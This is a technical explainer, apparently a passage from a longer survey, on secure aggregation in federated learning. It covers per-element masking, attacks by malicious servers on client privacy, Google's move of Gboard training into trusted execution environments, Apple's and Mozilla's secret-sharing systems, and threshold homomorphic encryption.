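Suimon and colleagues describe two ways clients could try to check the model itself. The server can prove cryptographically that it calculated the new model correctly from the clients' updates, but such proofs take a lot of computation. Clients can also look for unusual parameters, which takes little computation, but a client that receives only part of the model can't inspect the rest.

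### Withholding entries with too few contributors

Per-element aggregation, the method by Suimon and colleagues that withholds entries with too few contributors, extends *Flamingo* and doesn't depend on such checks. Each client shares an additional mask with every decryptor but adds it only to its non-zero entries. The server tells the decryptors which clients contributed to each entry, and they return the combined mask for an entry only if enough clients contributed to it.

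The server gains nothing by lying about which clients contributed. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 100 and only client 3 has a non-zero value in some entry. The value is 9 and the client adds the mask 62, so the server has 71. The server then falsely claims that clients 1 and 2 also contributed. Their masks for this entry would be 15 and 48, so the decryptor returns 62 + 15 + 48 = 125, which is 25 modulo 100. The server subtracts 25 from 71 and gets 46. It learns nothing about the 9 from this result because it doesn't know the masks 15 and 48.

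Colluding clients can falsely claim to have contributed, so the decryptors must add the number of possible colluders to the threshold. To guarantee at least ten honest contributions when 25 clients may collude, an entry needs 35 contributors. The model then learns nothing from entries that fewer than 35 clients change, although Suimon and colleagues report little effect on its performance.

The committee has the most extra work. In *Flamingo*, decryptors return short shares, but here they have to return the masks themselves, because a seed would reveal the masks for all entries. One test setting had 256 clients, 40 decryptors and updates with 5 million entries. The fully connected layers that the method protects make up 5% to 40% of the update. If a fifth of the entries need protection, each decryptor has to download about 32 MB of data showing which entries are non-zero, at one bit per entry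 and client, and return up to 4 MB of masks, compared with roughly 8 KB for 256 ordinary shares. Each client also has to generate 40 more masks for the protected entries. Suimon and colleagues consider this extra work acceptable.

Telling the server which entries are non-zero also gives it exactly the information it needs for the second attack by Pasquini and colleagues. In that attack, two non-zero entries are enough to reveal that a photo is present. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't protect against such inferences.

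Some reconstruction attacks might still work. In the attack by Gong and colleagues, one neuron responds to a single image, the next to two, and so on, and the server isolates each image by comparing neighbouring neurons. If the server sent such a model to everyone, most of the entries for these neurons would have many contributors, so the decryptors would release them.

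## What do deployed systems use?

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, used secure aggregation for years to hide phones' updates from the server. In October 2026, Google announced that phones now upload encrypted training data for Gboard's models instead of updates. Apple and Mozilla also use secret sharing in their products, but to collect statistics rather than to train models.

### Gboard before the change

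*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google's keyboard combined federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy to improve its predictions and corrections. By February 2024, all of Gboard's neural next-word models, more than 30 across at least 15 countries, had a formal privacy guarantee, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Their ε values ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. The strongest guarantee allows one person's participation to make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely, and the weakest up to about 880,000 times.

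Google also used federated learning for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how each phone training the model adds part of the noise needed for differential privacy. Google later deployed Willow, which needs only one message per phone, and again had each phone add part of the noise.

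Gboard's language models used a different kind of noise, from a method called DP-FTRL. The noise in one round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds, which makes the model more accurate. One party has to generate the noise for all the rounds. In the old system this was the server, so users had to trust the server to generate it.

### Why Google changed the system

Google Research announced a replacement on 2 October 2026 in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. The paper of the same name by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explains what was wrong with the old system. Phones had to calculate the gradients themselves, which limited the size of the models. Owners could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on their phones to check that it used secure aggregation, but they could not check what the server did with the sum.

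The old system also depended on thousands of phones being available at the same time. While Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part, so their owners had more influence on the model.

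*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, also mentions the "fragility and overhead" of distributed noise with cryptography. By then, Google had tried an alternative on a smaller task, finding words that Gboard users type but its dictionary lacks. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes that system, which already used the hardware that the new training system depends on.

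### How the new system works

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor and its memory that runs a program on data the machine's operator can't read. In a process called attestation, the hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the program so that others can check which one is running. Google uses versions made by AMD and Intel.

Training works as follows:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the training program and the fingerprints of the software that will run it.
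2. A key service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments, creates a pair of encryption keys. Each phone checks that both the key service's software and the access policy are in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data with the public key, ties the data to the policy, and uploads it. Its work is now finished.
4. When enough phones have uploaded data, Google starts the training program in a trusted execution environment. The key service hands over the decryption key only if the software matches the policy.
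5. The program trains the model, usually with the help of other trusted execution environments whose fingerprints it checks first. It releases only results to which it has added noise.

Anyone can read the program in the log and rebuild the surrounding software from its source code to compare fingerprints. However, the phones check only that the policy is public, not that the program protects privacy. Daly and colleagues leave it to the program's author to add enough noise before releasing a result. A program that added none could therefore run, and the safeguard works only if an outsider reads the program in the log and notices.

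The key service also prevents the operator from repeating a round to get less noise. If the operator could restart training from an old backup after a crash and release the same result again with new noise, they could average the two versions and reduce the noise by about 30%. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the backups of rounds 200 to 205, but not from earlier ones, because it has already released the result of round 200.

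The decryption keys expire after a set time, for example 30 days. The key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

### What Google measured

The new system collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that didn't upload anything had no suitable data.

Having all the data in advance also reduces the noise needed, because the program can use every upload about equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. For an English model, Google had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each of 5,000 rounds, so each upload took part at most three times. In the old system, phones could return every six days, and the privacy calculation had to allow for a phone taking part eight times.

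| English model | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one phone could join, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two appearances | 561 | 1,822 |
| Relative noise needed for the same guarantee | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy budget in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for the live test's models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The privacy budget here is a measure called zCDP. For normally distributed noise, it equals Δ²/2, where Δ is again the distance between two possible results relative to the noise. Reducing the budget to a third therefore divides Δ by only about 1.7. Someone trying to tell whether a particular phone's data was included would then be wrong at least 37% of the time, up from 29%. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls from about 8.3 to 4.7.

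In the live test, Google gave the models to groups of 3.5 million devices each. Users typed about as fast and changed suggestions about as often as with the previous model. Daly and colleagues also mention better accuracy as a benefit, but this test supports only the claim that users got stronger privacy without losing usability.

The new system hasn't yet removed the limit on model size either. The largest model Google has trained in it has 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environments.

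### What users give up

The biggest change is that the training data leaves the phone. This would not count as federated learning under McMahan and colleagues' original description. In 2024, Google proposed a broader definition, which requires that clients control who may use their data and for what, wherever the computation takes place.

Secure aggregation protects an update as long as few enough clients collude with the server and the cryptography holds. In the new system, confidentiality doesn't depend on how many phones collude, but it does depend on AMD's and Intel's hardware. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that researchers regularly find side channels in such hardware and will probably find more. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as the timing of a calculation, that reveals something about the data. *Supercharging Federated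 Intelligence Retrieval* (2026), which proposes a system for searching documents held by different institutions, assumes that the hardware works correctly and leaves out side channels.

A successful attack on a trusted execution environment would also reveal more than one on secure aggregation. It may expose the text itself, whereas an attacker who breaks secure aggregation gets a client's update and still has to recover the data from it. An attack on the key service could expose every upload whose key hasn't expired.

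However, the new design stops several attacks by a malicious server. The server gains nothing by sending doctored models to phones, because phones no longer calculate gradients. If the operator loads a doctored model into the protected environment, a properly written program still limits each phone's influence and adds noise before releasing anything. The old system had no comparable way to show outsiders that the server added the noise.

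Google is also working on combining the two approaches. Gascón and Raykova describe a protocol much like Willow, in which each phone sends one encrypted message and small committees of phones help decrypt the sum. The server runs this protocol inside a trusted execution environment. If the hardware's protection fails, an attacker sees only encrypted contributions, because the protocol decrypts only their sum.

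This protocol only adds numbers, so phones would have to calculate gradients again if Google wanted to train models with it. Its first planned use is in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content. Google wants to measure how well the detectors work without seeing what triggered them.

### Secret sharing in other products

Apple uses secure aggregation to choose photos for the Memories feature in its Photos app. The system counts how often people photograph each category of scene at each place, and it uses Prio's range checks to reject invalid contributions. According to Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*, the system has supported Memories since iOS 16 and has found frequencies for 4.5 million combinations of place and category, with groups of 150,000 contributions.

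Mozilla uses a system based on Prio to collect statistics from its Firefox browser, such as how many users visit a page with a known technical problem. *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023) describes the original plan, in which Mozilla runs one of two servers and Divvi Up, a service of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), runs the other. Users therefore depend on ISRG not to hand over its shares.

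Mozilla's *Data Collection* now lists this method among the approved ways to handle sensitive browsing data, and ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) confirms that Divvi Up is in production use. The report also mentions work on a machine learning extension that would let the servers check the length of a hidden vector, and so tell whether a client has clipped its update.

The internet standard for these systems isn't finished. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how clients and two servers exchange the shares. The working group had planned to submit the protocol for publication in December 2023, but in October 2026 it published a 20th draft. The text still needs revisions and depends on another unfinished document. The specification of Prio3 by Barnes and colleagues is also a draft. Companies can already use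 the protocol, as Mozilla does, but may have to adapt their software when it changes.

Meta chose trusted hardware earlier than Google did, but keeps the training data on the phones. Daly and colleagues explain that in Meta's Papaya system, phones calculate updates and a trusted execution environment adds them up. The phones don't have to work in synchronised rounds. Pairwise masks would make working without such rounds difficult, because both phones in a pair must contribute to the same sum.

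### Frameworks and prototypes

Flower's *Secure Aggregation* documents ready-made versions of the 2017 protocol and SecAgg+ that developers can use, with adjustable tolerance for dropouts. When Li and colleagues added these protocols to Flower in 2022, two alternatives, PySyft and OpenFL, relied on trusted hardware that was hard to configure, and a third, CrypTen, used cryptographic methods that couldn't handle dropouts.

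A ready-made protocol can still have weaknesses. The 2022 version for Flower generated its masks with Python's standard random function, which isn't designed for cryptography, so the security proof for masks doesn't apply to that version.

Hospitals and banks also use federated learning. Daly and colleagues mention systems for medical records and fraud detection. However, a federated system doesn't necessarily hide individual updates.

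In *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection*, Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues (2024) tested secret sharing for hospitals in a simulation. They divided brain scans from 618 people among three or four simulated clients, which split their models into additive shares. With three clients, average accuracy was 82.1% with secret sharing, 82.9% with ordinary federated averaging and 83.3% when training on all the data in one place. With four clients, it was 81.0% with secret sharing and 81.1% with federated averaging. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, as expected, because secret sharing changes the sum only through rounding.

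The test provides less evidence about whether the method would work in real hospitals, because additive sharing fails if one participant disconnects, and all the simulated clients ran on the researchers' own computers.

### Comparison with threshold homomorphic encryption

Institutions could also use homomorphic encryption, but in its simplest version, whoever has the key can decrypt individual updates as well as the sum. Threshold homomorphic encryption avoids this by splitting the key among the clients, so that at least t of them have to help decrypt anything.

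*An Explainable Federated Intrusion Detection Framework for SDN Using Distributed Key Generation* (Shamim, Kodera and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for detecting attacks on computer networks. The clients create the key together, so nobody ever has all of it, and the server has no part of it. In tests with 4, 8 and 12 clients, the models detected attacks with over 99% accuracy.

Much as with Shamir's scheme, t clients who collude with the server can decrypt any update. Shamim and colleagues also assume that clients follow the decryption procedure. Otherwise, a malicious server could send them one client's encrypted update and claim it was the sum, and the clients couldn't tell the difference by looking at it.

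Encryption makes updates much larger. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) measured this for a related method in which every client has its own key. The encrypted data was about 12 times as large as the original, however many clients took part, so a 4 MB update would become about 48 MB. That is far more traffic than with the 2017 protocol, but far less than when 100 clients share whole updates with Shamir's scheme.

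Even small devices can handle the computation. Emmaka and Tran's method took less than a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. A workstation needed 1.7 seconds in the 2017 tests, though the two times aren't directly comparable. Unlike generating masks, encrypting an update doesn't take longer when more clients take part.

In Emmaka and Tran's protocol, each client sends only one message, which contains its encrypted update and the information needed for decryption. Clients add masks to the decryption information that cancel when the server sums it. Without these masks, the server could use each client's decryption information to read its update. If a client disconnects, the remaining masks probably won't cancel, as in any protocol with pairwise masks. Threshold encryption avoids this problem but needs a second round for decryption.

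| | Shamir shares of whole updates | 2017 protocol | Threshold homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reveal one client's update | t share-holders | the server and t clients | the server and t key-holders |
| Upload, relative to plain federated learning | about 100 times with 100 clients | 1.73 times with 1,024 clients | about 12 times in the related method |
| A client disconnects before sending its update | the sum leaves it out | the server has to rebuild its masks | the sum leaves it out |
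| Clients needed at the end | t | t | t |
| Errors in the sum | only from rounding | only from rounding | from rounding and encryption |

Sending 12 times as much data may be acceptable for a few hospitals with fast connections because it makes dropouts simpler to handle, but it is harder to justify for phones. Willow avoids most of the extra traffic by using threshold decryption only for the short keys.
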